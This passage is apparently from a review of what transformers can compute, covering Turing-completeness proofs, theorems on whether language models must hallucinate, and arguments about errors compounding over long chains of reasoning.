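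Li and Wang still use hard attention. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, proved universality for softmax attention, with scores multiplied by log n. Softmax attention is good at counting but has difficulty picking out the exact position of a Turing machine's head, so the proof simulates a counter machine, which has a few counters that it can raise, lower and compare with zero. Such machines are as powerful as Turing machines but very slow, because they have to store a whole tape as one number and change it by small fixed amounts. Fifty bits of tape can become a number of around 10¹⁵. The construction works for all inputs if the model has relative position codes. Without them, it works for some kinds of input, such as strings of a single repeated letter, but programs of this kind cannot recognise palindromes.

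Brösamle and Eckstein use softmax and round the numbers as real hardware does. Their construction adds no slowdown, but the depth and width of the network grow with the logarithm of the machine's running time. They calculate that bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, is precise enough for texts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. The same rounding can make the older logarithmic-precision constructions fail on short texts, even at 32 bits.

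The table compares how these constructions grow, ignoring constant factors, when they simulate t steps of a machine that uses s cells of tape.

| Construction | Attention | Bits per number | Depth and width | Window | Written tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | hard, averaging | log t | constant | t | t |
| Li and colleagues | softmax | constant | width log t | t log t | t log t |
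| Li and Wang | hard, averaging | constant | constant | s | t × s |
| Jiang and colleagues | softmax | t | constant | exponential in t | exponential in t |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | softmax | log log t | both log t | t | t |

The window grows in every row, so none of these results describes a network that stays entirely fixed as its inputs get longer. But together they show that universality doesn't depend on any single idealisation, whether hard attention, high precision or a growing number of parameters.

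A universal machine can simulate any other machine from a description of it, so one set of weights is enough to compute every computable function. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) constructs such a transformer, in which the prompt serves as the program and is the only thing that changes from one function to another. The paper includes the caveat that practical transformers have bounded context windows.

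### Finite windows and external memory

A deployed model has a fixed window, a fixed vocabulary and fixed precision. A window of 256,000 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, can hold about 4.25 million bits, or roughly half a megabyte. If the model uses greedy decoding and sees only the last 256,000 tokens, those tokens fully determine the next one. There are about 10^1,280,000 possible windows, so a text that never ends must eventually repeat one, and from then on it loops. Such a system is a finite-state machine and cannot be Turing-complete.

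The usual reply is that this is true of every physical computer. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory also has finitely many states, but people still call it a universal computer because its processor can run any program if someone attaches enough storage. A loop that might begin only after 10¹'²⁸⁰'⁰⁰⁰ tokens also has no practical importance. The reply is good, but it holds only if someone can add memory to a language model without replacing the model.

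Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, argue that most proofs of universality do not show that any single model is universal. If a proof needs a larger window or more precise numbers for longer inputs, it describes a family of models, one for each size. They compare this with circuits, where any problem that a Turing machine solves in T(n) steps can be solved by circuits of about T(n)² gates, one for each input length, but this does not make any single circuit universal. By their definition, a claim of Turing-completeness must be about a fixed transformer together with a fixed procedure for choosing which tokens go into its window.

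A longer window may not be enough even in theory. Ahvonen and colleagues proved that a fixed-precision encoder–decoder transformer without position codes, if it never stops, eventually repeats a sequence of distinct tokens forever, even though it can read everything it has written. Its decoder can detect only whether something has occurred earlier, and eventually those facts stop changing. From then on, each token is determined by the one before it. Li and Wang's network also has fixed precision, but its position codes let it pick out the oldest token in the window, which makes the additional memory usable.

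Cui and colleagues find that, for a fixed model, the surrounding software determines how powerful the system is. Many coding assistants summarise the conversation when the context window fills up, then continue from the summary. A system that reads its input once in this way can recognise only regular languages. It cannot, for example, check whether the second half of an arbitrarily long text repeats the first. Once the first half contains more information than the window can hold, some different first halves must produce the same summary, and the system cannot tell them apart. Brösamle and Eckstein show that a system using summaries can have the power of a Turing machine, but only because they let the window grow with the memory the machine uses.

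A different procedure keeps the whole text as a queue outside the model. At each step, the model reads the front of the queue and produces a new token, and the software removes the first token and adds the new one to the back. Cui and colleagues prove that this system has the power of a Turing machine whose memory is proportional to the length of the input, even if the model can read only two tokens at a time. They draw on Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, who showed in 2024 that such a system becomes fully Turing-complete if each step can add up to two tokens, because the text can then grow. In 2023, Schuurmans argued that an existing language model becomes universal when software lets it read and write an external memory. According to Cui and colleagues, he gave experimental evidence that a real model could carry out every single-step operation of a Turing-complete language, but did not prove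 that a transformer must be able to.

External memory therefore resolves the objection, and agents that keep notes in files already have a version of it. But a network that reads two tokens at a time is little more than a small table of rules, and the queue supplies the memory. If the software can run Python programs, the system is Turing-complete regardless of what the model does. Universality is thus easy for a system to achieve, and it is little evidence of the quality of the model inside.

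A window of 256,000 tokens still has ample room for the 5,000 gates of the circuit, or for tens of thousands of cup swaps with the order written out after each one. According to the theorems, written steps can in principle overcome the depth limit on tasks of that size, even if the finite window means the model is not a universal computer in the strict sense.

### Steps that a model could take and steps that it learns

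Merrill and Sabharwal point out that any limit on what a transformer can express also limits what it can learn, but their constructions do not guarantee that a transformer can learn everything it can express. The errors that trained models made in long addition illustrate this gap.

Jiang and colleagues offer one of the few guarantees about learning. They consider an idealised learner that sees correct chains of thought for all inputs up to some length and chooses a transformer that reproduces them, preferring small and simple ones. If the task can be expressed in C-RASP, a small set of operations that count tokens and compare the totals, there is a training length beyond which the chosen transformer is correct on inputs of every length. C-RASP can express parity with written steps but not in a single pass. The single-pass limit fits Chiang and Cholak's observation that transformers fail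 to learn parity in practice. Jiang and colleagues also trained real transformers on problems about numbers, such as recognising primes, and report that the models generalised to longer inputs.

The guarantee is still far from practical. It does not specify how long the training inputs must be, and the idealised learner picks its solution by a rule that ordinary training need not follow. It also requires a correct chain for every training example.

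Brösamle and Eckstein tested whether a more realistic theory predicts training results better. They trained small transformers to imitate a standard search procedure on Sudoku puzzles: fill in a cell, continue, and go back when a contradiction appears. Models that periodically replaced their working with a summary reliably solved very hard puzzles. Models of the same size that kept the entire chain failed once the text exceeded a certain length. Moving from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference, although theories that assume logarithmic precision suggest that more precise numbers should help. Enlarging the network, as their own theorem suggests, clearly improved performance on long texts. They caution that their theory also overestimates learning in some cases, because transformers are hard to train on the regular languages that, according to the theory, they can recognise.

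Even a model that has learned the right procedure may not follow it at every step. In these proofs, the network always writes the highest-scoring token, and its weights ensure that this token is correct. Suppose that a trained model gives the correct token a probability of 99.9 percent at each step of a simulation. With greedy decoding, it makes no mistakes and computes the same function as the theoretical construction. With sampling at temperature 1, it writes a wrong token about once in a thousand steps. In the machine that adds 1 to a binary number, recording one move as right instead of left would put the head two cells off at every later step, because the model works out the head's position from all the recorded moves. The theorems establish that a correct chain exists, but a model could satisfy them and still almost never complete that chain.

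## The view that every model must be wrong somewhere

A system that can compute everything a Turing machine can is also subject to every limit on Turing machines. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Several authors argue from results of this kind that every language model must give some wrong answers, however large it is and however many steps it writes. Others reach a similar conclusion from statistics. Both groups call the wrong answers hallucinations, a word that usually means plausible falsehoods but in the theorems about computability covers any incorrect output.

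### Correct answers that differ from every model's

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) study a "formal world" in which every question s has exactly one correct answer, f(s). A model is any program that always stops and returns an answer, and it learns from a stream of questions paired with their correct answers. It hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage of training, it answers at least one question incorrectly. Xu and colleagues ask whether a fixed training procedure could prevent hallucination for every possible f.

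Their proof uses the diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts from a list of models that a program can generate, such as all programs with a polynomial time limit, which Xu and colleagues take to include every existing language model. Each model passes through many states in training, so the proof merges them into a single list by giving state j of model i the place (i + j)(i + j + 1)/2 + j. The list begins with untrained model 0, untrained model 1, and model 0 after one example. The possible questions are finite strings of symbols, so they also fit into a list. A table can then show what every entry answers to every question:

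| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Entry 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Entry 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Correct answer | no | yes | no |

The last row comes from the diagonal. By definition, the correct answer to the nth question differs from the nth entry's answer. Entry 1 is therefore wrong on question 1, entry 2 is wrong on question 2, and so on through the list. More training doesn't help, because the trained states are also on the list.

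One error per model might be negligible, so Xu and colleagues strengthen the construction. They make the correct answer to question n differ from the answers of the first n entries, which is always possible because there are infinitely many strings. Entry n is then wrong on question n and every later question. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) try to prove that each model makes infinitely many errors even when only two answers are possible, by returning to each model infinitely often. Their formula for choosing the model, k mod (k + 1), always equals k, so the printed proof reaches each model only once. Taking the models in the order 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 and so on would repair it.

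These correct answers are computable. To find f for question n, a program generates the list up to entry n, runs the relevant entries on the question and picks a different answer. Some program therefore answers every question in this world perfectly, and it is simply missing from the list. If the list contains all polynomial-time programs, f must take longer than polynomial time. (The time hierarchy theorem uses similar reasoning to prove that computers can solve more problems in more time.)

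No program can list all the programs that always stop, since f would then be on the list and would differ from itself. For models in general, Xu and colleagues therefore prove the weaker result that each model is wrong infinitely often on some f, which may differ between models. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) strengthens this result by constructing a single set of truths on which every computable model fails infinitely often. No program can compute those truths, because it would itself be a model without errors.

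The construction looks artificial because it defines the correct answer to question 57 only as one that differs from what certain models answer. Xu and colleagues give a more familiar version about orderings, such as a ranking of films. For every model there is a computable ranking on which it keeps getting comparisons wrong, however many other comparisons it has learned from. But the proof still chooses the ranking to make the model fail, and nobody has shown that any real ranking has this property.

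The theorem still applies to models that use prompting or chains of thought, and to combinations of several models, because the resulting system is still one program. Xu and colleagues exempt models that get information about f from outside, for instance from a knowledge base. The outside source has to contain information about the particular f in question, because a model with a fixed database is still a program, and there is another f on which it fails.

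Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, objects that real prompts and answers have limited length, so there are only finitely many questions and enough data could in theory cover them all. A counting argument by Mohsin and colleagues shows that this helps little in practice. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights has 16 trillion bits, while a table of yes-or-no answers to every possible 44-bit question has about 17.6 trillion entries. Almost all such tables therefore match no setting of the weights, even though a 44-bit question is shorter than six letters of ordinary text. However, these tables have no pattern, so they resemble long lists of coin tosses more than reasoning problems.

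### Questions that no program can decide

People do ask whether a given program will stop, and Turing's halting problem shows that a model must get some of these questions wrong. Mohsin and colleagues consider a model that answers "stops" or "runs forever" for every program and input. Suppose it were wrong in only finitely many cases. Adding a table of the right answers for those cases would then produce a program that solves the halting problem. This program would exist even if nobody knew what to put in the table. Turing proved that no such program exists, so the model must be wrong in infinitely many cases.

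The proof requires the model to answer every time. A program could avoid every error by running the given program for a million steps, reporting that it stops if it does so in that time, and otherwise replying "I don't know", but this would leave many questions unanswered. Undecidability also doesn't imply that there is one program every model must misjudge, because for each program one of the two answers is right and some model gives it. Mohsin and colleagues point out that programmers do ask whether a loop will terminate, but many loops are simple enough that a short proof can settle the question.

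In *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This*, Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024) extend the argument to compiling the training data, retrieving facts, classifying what the user wants and generating the text. They draw on Gödel's first incompleteness theorem and on the undecidability of whether a program halts, accepts a given input, or accepts any input at all. They conclude that each of these stages has a non-zero probability of hallucination, which fact-checking cannot eliminate. Even if this is right, that probability may be one in a trillion. Undecidability also concerns how a procedure behaves over infinitely many inputs, so it does not imply any chance of error on an ordinary question, such as what the capital of France is.

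### A program that only an outsider can certify

A system can avoid errors by abstaining, but it may then fail to solve problems that humans can solve. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim, although it may answer "don't know". Panigrahy and Sharan relate accuracy to safety, since a confident wrong answer can do more harm than no answer. A system is trusted if a group of people assume it is accurate. It has human-level reasoning if it has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

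Suppose a system A examines programs and certifies some of them as "well-behaved", meaning that they stop on every input. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program, Gödel_program, that takes as input another program P and a trace T, which is a complete record of the steps of a run. Gödel_program checks whether T is a genuine record of A examining P and certifying it. If not, Gödel_program stops. If so, it runs P on the input (P, T) and returns something different from P's result.

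If A is accurate, Gödel_program always stops, because it runs P only when A has certified that P stops. But A can never certify Gödel_program. If it did, there would be a trace T* of that run. Given its own text and T* as input, Gödel_program would have to return something different from what it returns on that input, which is impossible. People who trust A can therefore prove that Gödel_program is well-behaved, while A can only abstain. Retraining A to accept this program produces a new system with its own Gödel_program.

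Panigrahy and Sharan prove several variants. One extends the result to other properties of programs, including whether a program ever enters a harmful state. Another adds a time limit: for any number of steps T, there is a program with a short proof that it does not stop within T steps, but an accurate system must answer "don't know" about it unless the system runs for almost T steps. A third requires only that the system's stated probabilities be right to within 0.25. Even then, there is a program that provably stops with a probability of at least 99 percent, but on which the system always abstains.

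The definition of human-level reasoning is strict, because a single unsolved problem is enough to fail it. A mathematician would fail it if a colleague could prove something she had no chance of proving. The human proof also assumes that A is accurate. If A isn't, Gödel_program may run forever. The theorem doesn't prevent A from working out that if A is accurate, the program is well-behaved. People who trust A add the premise that it is accurate, and the theorem doesn't require them to have good grounds for that premise.

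People have long disputed whether humans escape such limits. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that humans can see the truth of statements that a formal system cannot prove, so human insight must exceed that of any machine. A standard objection is that humans cannot be certain that their own reasoning is sound. Panigrahy and Sharan do not endorse the Lucas–Penrose argument, and their construction suggests that a similar limit could apply to people. If a computer could simulate a person's judgements about programs, there would be a Gödel_program for her as well. She could certify it only by assuming her own accuracy, while others who trusted her could prove that it stops. If no computer can simulate human reasoning, theorems about programs do not apply to people, but people could still make mistakes. Bowen Xu notes that people cannot solve undecidable problems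 either, and that a model can respond that it cannot solve the problem, as a sensible person would.

### Facts that appear once in the training text

A model that samples its tokens has some chance of error, because softmax gives every token, and therefore every false sentence, a positive probability. Since this is easy to prove, Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, ask how large the total probability of false statements has to be.

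The argument concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. The training set consists of n documents drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Each document contains at most one such fact, and all of the facts are true. The trained model generates text without a prompt. It is calibrated if the statements to which it gives a particular probability appear, on average, with that frequency in real text. A weather forecaster is calibrated in the same sense if it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which she predicts a 30 percent chance.

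Even a large training set leaves out some true facts. A method due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates how much probability these missing facts have. If 20 of the 100 birds in a birdwatcher's notebook belong to species that she saw only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20 percent. In the same way, the share of training facts that appear exactly once estimates the chance that the next true fact will be new. A calibrated model has to give unseen statements about that much probability in total. It cannot tell which of them are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of this probability falls on false statements. With high probability over the training data,

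rate of hallucination ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small terms

The small terms shrink as the training set grows and as the ratio of false statements to true ones rises. The simplest version of the bound assumes that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency.

Kalai and Vempala suggest that perhaps half of all posts about people's lunches appear only once, in which case a calibrated model would invent about half of what it wrote about lunches. References to research articles usually appear several times, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent them. The same is true of systematic facts, such as 572 < 120523, which a model can work out by learning the underlying rule. Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable, because later training can reduce it by making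 the model less calibrated. Experiments in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) support this. Deliberately miscalibrating a model by concentrating probability on well-learned facts reduced hallucination, although the exact relation between hallucination, miscalibration and the share of facts seen only once varied with the model and the data.

Das and Srivastava (2026) prove in *Innovation* that giving up calibration is not enough by itself to avoid hallucination. They define a model's innovation rate as the total probability it gives to statements outside its training data. If each unseen statement has the same chance q of being true, a model with innovation rate r makes false statements at an expected rate of r(1 − q). If q is one in a million and r is 10 percent, the expected rate of false statements is almost 10 percent. More training data does not change this as long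 as the model keeps producing new statements at the same rate. In this framework, repeating statements from its training data is almost the only way for a model to avoid hallucination.

The assumption that matters most for reasoning is that a model cannot tell new true statements from new false ones. This is realistic for facts such as what a stranger ate for lunch, but not for sums, which follow from a rule even if the model has never seen them. If a model has learned to add, most of its correct sums may be new, and it can distinguish them from incorrect ones by calculating.

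### Generating statements and judging them

A more general bound also covers errors in systematic tasks. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, relate the errors a model generates to the errors it makes when it judges whether statements are valid. The test consists of equal parts genuine training text and randomly chosen errors. It treats the model as judging a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If err is the share of false statements in the model's own output, and err_iiv is the share of test statements it misjudges, then

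err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ is a weak measure of miscalibration that compares how much of the model's output lies above the threshold with how much of the training text does.

In the proof, 2 × err_iiv is the share of errors judged valid plus the share of genuine text judged invalid, because the test is half genuine text and half errors. Each error judged valid has a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|, so the model generates such errors at least as often as their share among all errors. Text at or below the threshold is judged invalid, and its share of the model's output matches its share of genuine text to within δ. Valid statements in this group make up at most |V|/|E| of all the model's output, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and the rest of the group must be false.

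A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.5 percent. If the model misjudges 10 percent of the test statements, its error rate is at least 19.5 percent minus δ. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. If δ were large, rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its predictions, so training should already have made that change.

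The bound assumes training data without errors, and in the version with prompts, the training and test prompts come from the same distribution. Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be higher when these assumptions fail. The bound does not say how large err_iiv is. For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues recover the earlier result and extend it to prompts and admissions of ignorance. They assume that each question has one right answer, chosen at random and independently of the others. If sr is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data (not counting "I don't know"), divided by the total number N of training examples, then with a probability of at least 99 percent,

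err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With 10 billion examples about birthdays, the second and third terms together subtract less than one percentage point. With a million examples, the third term alone subtracts about 12 points.

On systematic tasks, a model can make errors because models of its type cannot represent the task. A trigram model predicts each word from the previous two, so it makes the same prediction after "She lost it and was completely out of" as after "He lost it and was completely out of", although the first should continue with "her mind" and the second with "his mind". If both prompts are equally common, a trigram model is wrong on them at least half the time. A task that a model cannot express in a single pass would also lead to a minimum error rate, but its size would depend on how often the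 difficult inputs came up.

Writing out intermediate steps can remove such errors. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes a chain of thought, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

Kalai and colleagues also reject the claim that all models must hallucinate. A question-and-answer database with a calculator could answer a fixed set of questions, do well-formed sums and otherwise output "I don't know". It would never be wrong, but it would predict text very poorly, so the bound does not apply to it. Such a system is also compatible with Xu and colleagues' theorem, because under their definitions "I don't know" counts as an error whenever f gives another answer. They concede in their discussion, however, that a model that never answers never hallucinates.

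Most tests discourage abstention. They give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers the expected score. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. They propose telling the model that it loses t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so that answering raises its expected score only if its chance of being right exceeds t. For t = 0.9, the penalty is nine points. This part of the problem comes from how people score models, which they can change.

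### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

The theorems about computability prove that errors exist, but not how often anyone would encounter them. Suppose half of all users ask the first question on Xu and colleagues' list, a quarter ask the second, an eighth the third, and so on. The 21st model in their table is wrong on every question from the 21st onwards, but only about one user in a million would ask any of those infinitely many questions.

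Suzuki and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem. In their setup, each question has a set of acceptable answers, which need not be computable. They prove that for any distribution of questions, some training method makes the probability of an unacceptable answer arbitrarily small, with probability arbitrarily close to 1, given enough training data. The training questions must come from the same distribution as the later ones, and all the training answers must be acceptable. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that if hallucination is a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not the limit established by the diagonal argument.

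The training method in their proof is rote memorisation, in which the program stores every question with its answer and returns a blank for anything it has not seen. It succeeds once the data contain almost every question short enough to be at all common. With an alphabet of 27 characters and questions of up to 20 characters, the proof requires more than 10³⁰ examples. Suzuki and colleagues show that no method can do much better in the worst case without assumptions about language or the truths to be learned. Their theorem is therefore a good reply to anyone who infers frequent failure from the diagonal argument, but it does not show that an actual model can become reliable.

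It is also consistent with the statistical bounds. With so much data, hardly any facts would appear only once, so Kalai and Vempala's minimum would fall close to zero. But they note that in many real collections, a constant share of items appears exactly once even as the collection grows.

In his reply to Suzuki and colleagues, Bowen Xu challenges the assumption that future questions resemble the training data. He argues that an intelligent system operates in an open world, where tasks are not fixed in advance and old regularities may fail. Bertrand Russell's turkey, fed at the same time every day, concludes that it always will be, until the day it is slaughtered. On this view, errors of memory can be corrected, but errors of generalisation are inevitable, and a second model trained to detect them would have to generalise too. A system that always answered "I don't know" to new questions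 would be useless, since we expect a machine that has learned that x × 2 = x + x and 1 + 1 = 2 to work out 1 × 2.

This reply identifies a real restriction in the theorem of Suzuki and colleagues, but it does not establish that errors are inevitable. If the future may differ from the past, no generalisation is guaranteed to hold, but we cannot infer from this that any particular one will fail, or how often failures will occur. The objection is also weaker where the rules stay the same. Bowen Xu himself says that generalisation can work as intended in basic arithmetic, and the same should be true of following swaps or evaluating a circuit.

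## The view that small random errors add up to certain failure

A model that can swap two cups correctly can still make a mistake on any given swap, and a list of a thousand swaps gives it a thousand chances to do so. Yann LeCun's argument against current language models is about this kind of error, and it applies even when the network is deep enough to compute every step and some program could solve the whole task.

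### LeCun's formula

LeCun made the argument in his opening statement at a debate in New York, NYU's *Do language models need sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* (2023). LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, pictures all possible texts as a branching tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. Each new token follows one branch. If e is the probability that a token leaves the smaller tree, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

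P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

LeCun concludes that autoregressive models, which write one token at a time, are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". In a thread copied on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he grants that training can make e smaller but says it cannot eliminate the problem. His proposed redesign would use a model of the world to predict the results of a whole sequence of actions and search for the sequence that best meets its goals. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he still held this view in September 2025 and that his slide with the formula included the words "assuming independence of errors".

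The tree allows for questions with many good answers. All of them belong to the smaller tree, so a token is an error only if no correct answer continues from it. It is less clear whether a mistake counts as an error when the model then writes that the last line was wrong. If every line has to be correct, it does. If only the final result matters, the text is still inside the smaller tree, and e is the probability of a mistake that leaves no correct continuation, which may be much lower than the rate at which the model makes mistakes.

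### Two readings of the horizon

The formula also applies to larger steps, such as one cup swap or one line of a proof. With an error rate of 1 percent per step, a task of 100 steps succeeds 37 percent of the time, and a task of 1,000 steps succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts.

To find the horizon H, the length at which the success rate has fallen to a required level s, let p = 1 − e be the accuracy of a single step. Then pᴴ = s, and taking logarithms of both sides gives

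H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For s = 0.5 and p = 0.99, this is −0.693 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps. For p = 0.999, it is about 693 steps.

| Error rate per step | Success over 100 steps | 50% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | 7 | 1 | under 1 |
| 1% | 37% | 69 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 693 | 105 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 6,931 | 1,054 | 100 |

The table supports LeCun's pessimism about any given model. The model's success rate halves each time the task lengthens by its 50 percent horizon, and its 99 percent horizon is only about one sixty-ninth as long, whatever the error rate. A model that completes half of its 693-step tasks can complete 99 percent of its tasks only if they are at most ten steps long.

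Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive the same formula from LeCun's assumptions but draw a more hopeful conclusion. When the error rate e is small, the 50 percent horizon is close to 0.693/e, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Raising accuracy from 50 to 51 percent adds almost nothing to the horizon, while raising it from 98 to 99 percent extends it from 34 steps to 69. Suppose successive models have single-step accuracies of 50, 70.7, 84.1, 91.7, 95.8 and 97.9 percent. Each improvement is smaller than the last, so progress would appear to be slowing on a test of short questions, even though the horizon doubles with each model, from 1 step to 32.

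These two readings are compatible. A model with any fixed accuracy below 100 percent fails on long enough tasks, but for any fixed task length, some accuracy below 100 percent is good enough. To have an even chance of filling a window of 256,000 tokens without a fatal error, a model needs an error rate of about 2.7 per million tokens. That is demanding, but the formula doesn't rule it out. LeCun's slide gives no estimate of the error rate e, so the formula alone cannot show at what length a model becomes useless.

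### Copying an expert

Researchers who train machines to imitate people had met a similar problem more than a decade earlier. A program that learns to steer from recordings of a good driver sees only the situations that driver gets into. If it makes a mistake and drifts towards the edge of the road, it has no examples to follow there and is likely to make another. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) cite an earlier theorem by Ross and Bagnell that a program which errs with probability ε in the situations an expert gets into can make as many as T²ε mistakes on average over T steps.

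*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the square with the same reasoning as LeCun's. The program makes its first mistake at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, because it has to get the first t − 1 steps right. If it never recovers, it gets all T − t + 1 steps from step t onward wrong. The average number of wrong steps is then at most T²ε. With an error rate of 0.1 percent and 100 steps, the program gets about 4.9 steps wrong on average. If each mistake affected only its own step, the average would be 0.1.

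Ross and colleagues note that some problems do show this quadratic growth, but prove that it is avoidable under two conditions. The program's error rate must be ε in the situations its own actions lead to, and an expert who took over after a mistake must be able to recover at a limited cost u. The extra cost is then at most uTε, which grows only in proportion to T. Their training method, DAgger, meets the first condition by letting the program act, asking the expert what to do in each situation it reaches, and adding the answers to the training data. They tested it on a racing game and Super Mario Bros.

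DAgger stops one mistake from leading to many others, but it does not prevent the first one. The chance of a flawless run still falls towards zero as the task gets longer. That matters for a proof, which a single false line invalidates, but not necessarily for driving, where a car that drifts can return to its lane and still reach its destination.

In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) apply the theory to language models. In ordinary training, a model predicts each token from genuine text, but in use it continues from its own output. They show that this training is a form of imitation learning, so the model's total error over T tokens lies between Tε and T²ε. Error here means the gap between the model's probabilities and those of a reference model, not a false statement. They measured this gap for a small version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and found near-quadratic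 growth. With greedy decoding, the total error was 61 percent above the minimum of Tε. The theoretical worst case for texts of about 500 tokens is about 50,000 percent above that minimum, so the errors accumulated far more slowly than they could have.

More recent theory suggests that even the quadratic bound came partly from the way researchers measured training error. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses a learner that minimises the logarithmic loss, the usual measure in language-model training, and copies an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's complete runs and the expert's (a measure that is zero when two distributions are identical) is at most

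2 log(|Π|/δ) / n

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies the learner chooses from and n is the number of demonstrations. The length of the task does not appear. For a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 1 percent, the bound is about 0.004, whether the task has ten steps or ten thousand. In LeCun's terms, a longer demonstration also provides more examples, so e falls as the task lengthens. The result assumes that one of the candidates behaves exactly like the expert.

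If even the best model available to the learner has some error, the length of the text matters again. Rohatgi and Block (2025) prove in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that training on any objective based on next-token prediction can produce a model whose error is larger than the best model's by a factor that grows at least in proportion to length. Another way of learning from the same data could in principle keep this factor constant, though it might need far more computation. This partly supports LeCun, because the standard training objective has this weakness. But the result concerns how well the learner chooses among models, and it does not imply that every model that writes one token at a time must fail.

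### Steps that depend on one another

On the slide with his formula, LeCun refers to *Faith and Fate* (2023), in which Dziri and colleagues prove two propositions about tasks made of many smaller ones. The first covers steps that do not depend on each other. To multiply 4,728 by 3,271, one can multiply 4,728 by each of the four digits and add the results with the right shifts. Suppose that each partial product is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, and the addition is perfect. The answer is then correct if all n partial products are right, or if wrong ones happen to produce the right total. If the chance of such a coincidence is at most c, then

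P(correct) ≤ (1 − ε)ⁿ(1 − c) + c

If the error rate for each partial product is 5 percent, all four are right 81 percent of the time. With a 40-digit multiplier, all 40 are right 13 percent of the time.

The second proposition concerns steps that use the result of the previous one, as in tracking cups. Let sₙ be the probability that the result is right after n steps. It can be right because the previous result was right and the model made no mistake, or because the previous result was wrong and the model recovered, which happens with probability at most c. Adding the two cases gives

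sₙ ≤ (1 − ε)sₙ₋₁ + c(1 − sₙ₋₁)

As n grows, this upper limit approaches c/(c + ε). (In the paper's informal summary, the probability of failure "decreases" with n and the bound omits this limit, but in the derivation failure becomes more likely.) With an error rate of 1 percent and a recovery rate of 0.01 percent, the limit is about 1 percent, so long tasks nearly always fail. The limit rises to 50 percent if the recovery rate is 1 percent, and to 91 percent if it is 10 percent.

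The pessimistic conclusion therefore depends on c being much smaller than ε. *Faith and Fate* justifies this by treating recovery as luck, in which a wrong intermediate result happens to lead to the right one. Such luck is rare in many tasks. If a model has the cups in the wrong order and then swaps them correctly, the order stays wrong, and only a second mistake could cancel the first. But a model that rereads its work and fixes an error isn't relying on luck, so we can't infer how often it will do this from how rare lucky recoveries are. In the paper's experiments, with models from 2023 or earlier, 82.3 percent of the correct answers to problems multiplying a four-digit number by a two-digit number had at least one mistake in the intermediate steps. Dziri and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised these products rather than repaired their mistakes.

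They also point out that the propositions apply to any good but imperfect method of solving such tasks. This weakens LeCun's case for a redesign, since the mathematics isn't specific to writing one token at a time. A system that plans with a model of the world would also have to chain its predictions. The blog post *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* argues that small errors in these predictions would accumulate too, and the plan would drift from reality.

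### A theorem about single-path reasoning

Liao (2026), in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, argues that a model loses track of the correct conclusion over a long enough chain of reasoning, even if the task involves no search. For a question whose answer is equally likely to be yes or no, Liao defines the "decision advantage" ρ as 1 minus twice the error rate of the best possible guess from the model's internal state. ρ is 1 if the state determines the answer and 0 if the best guess is no better than a coin toss.

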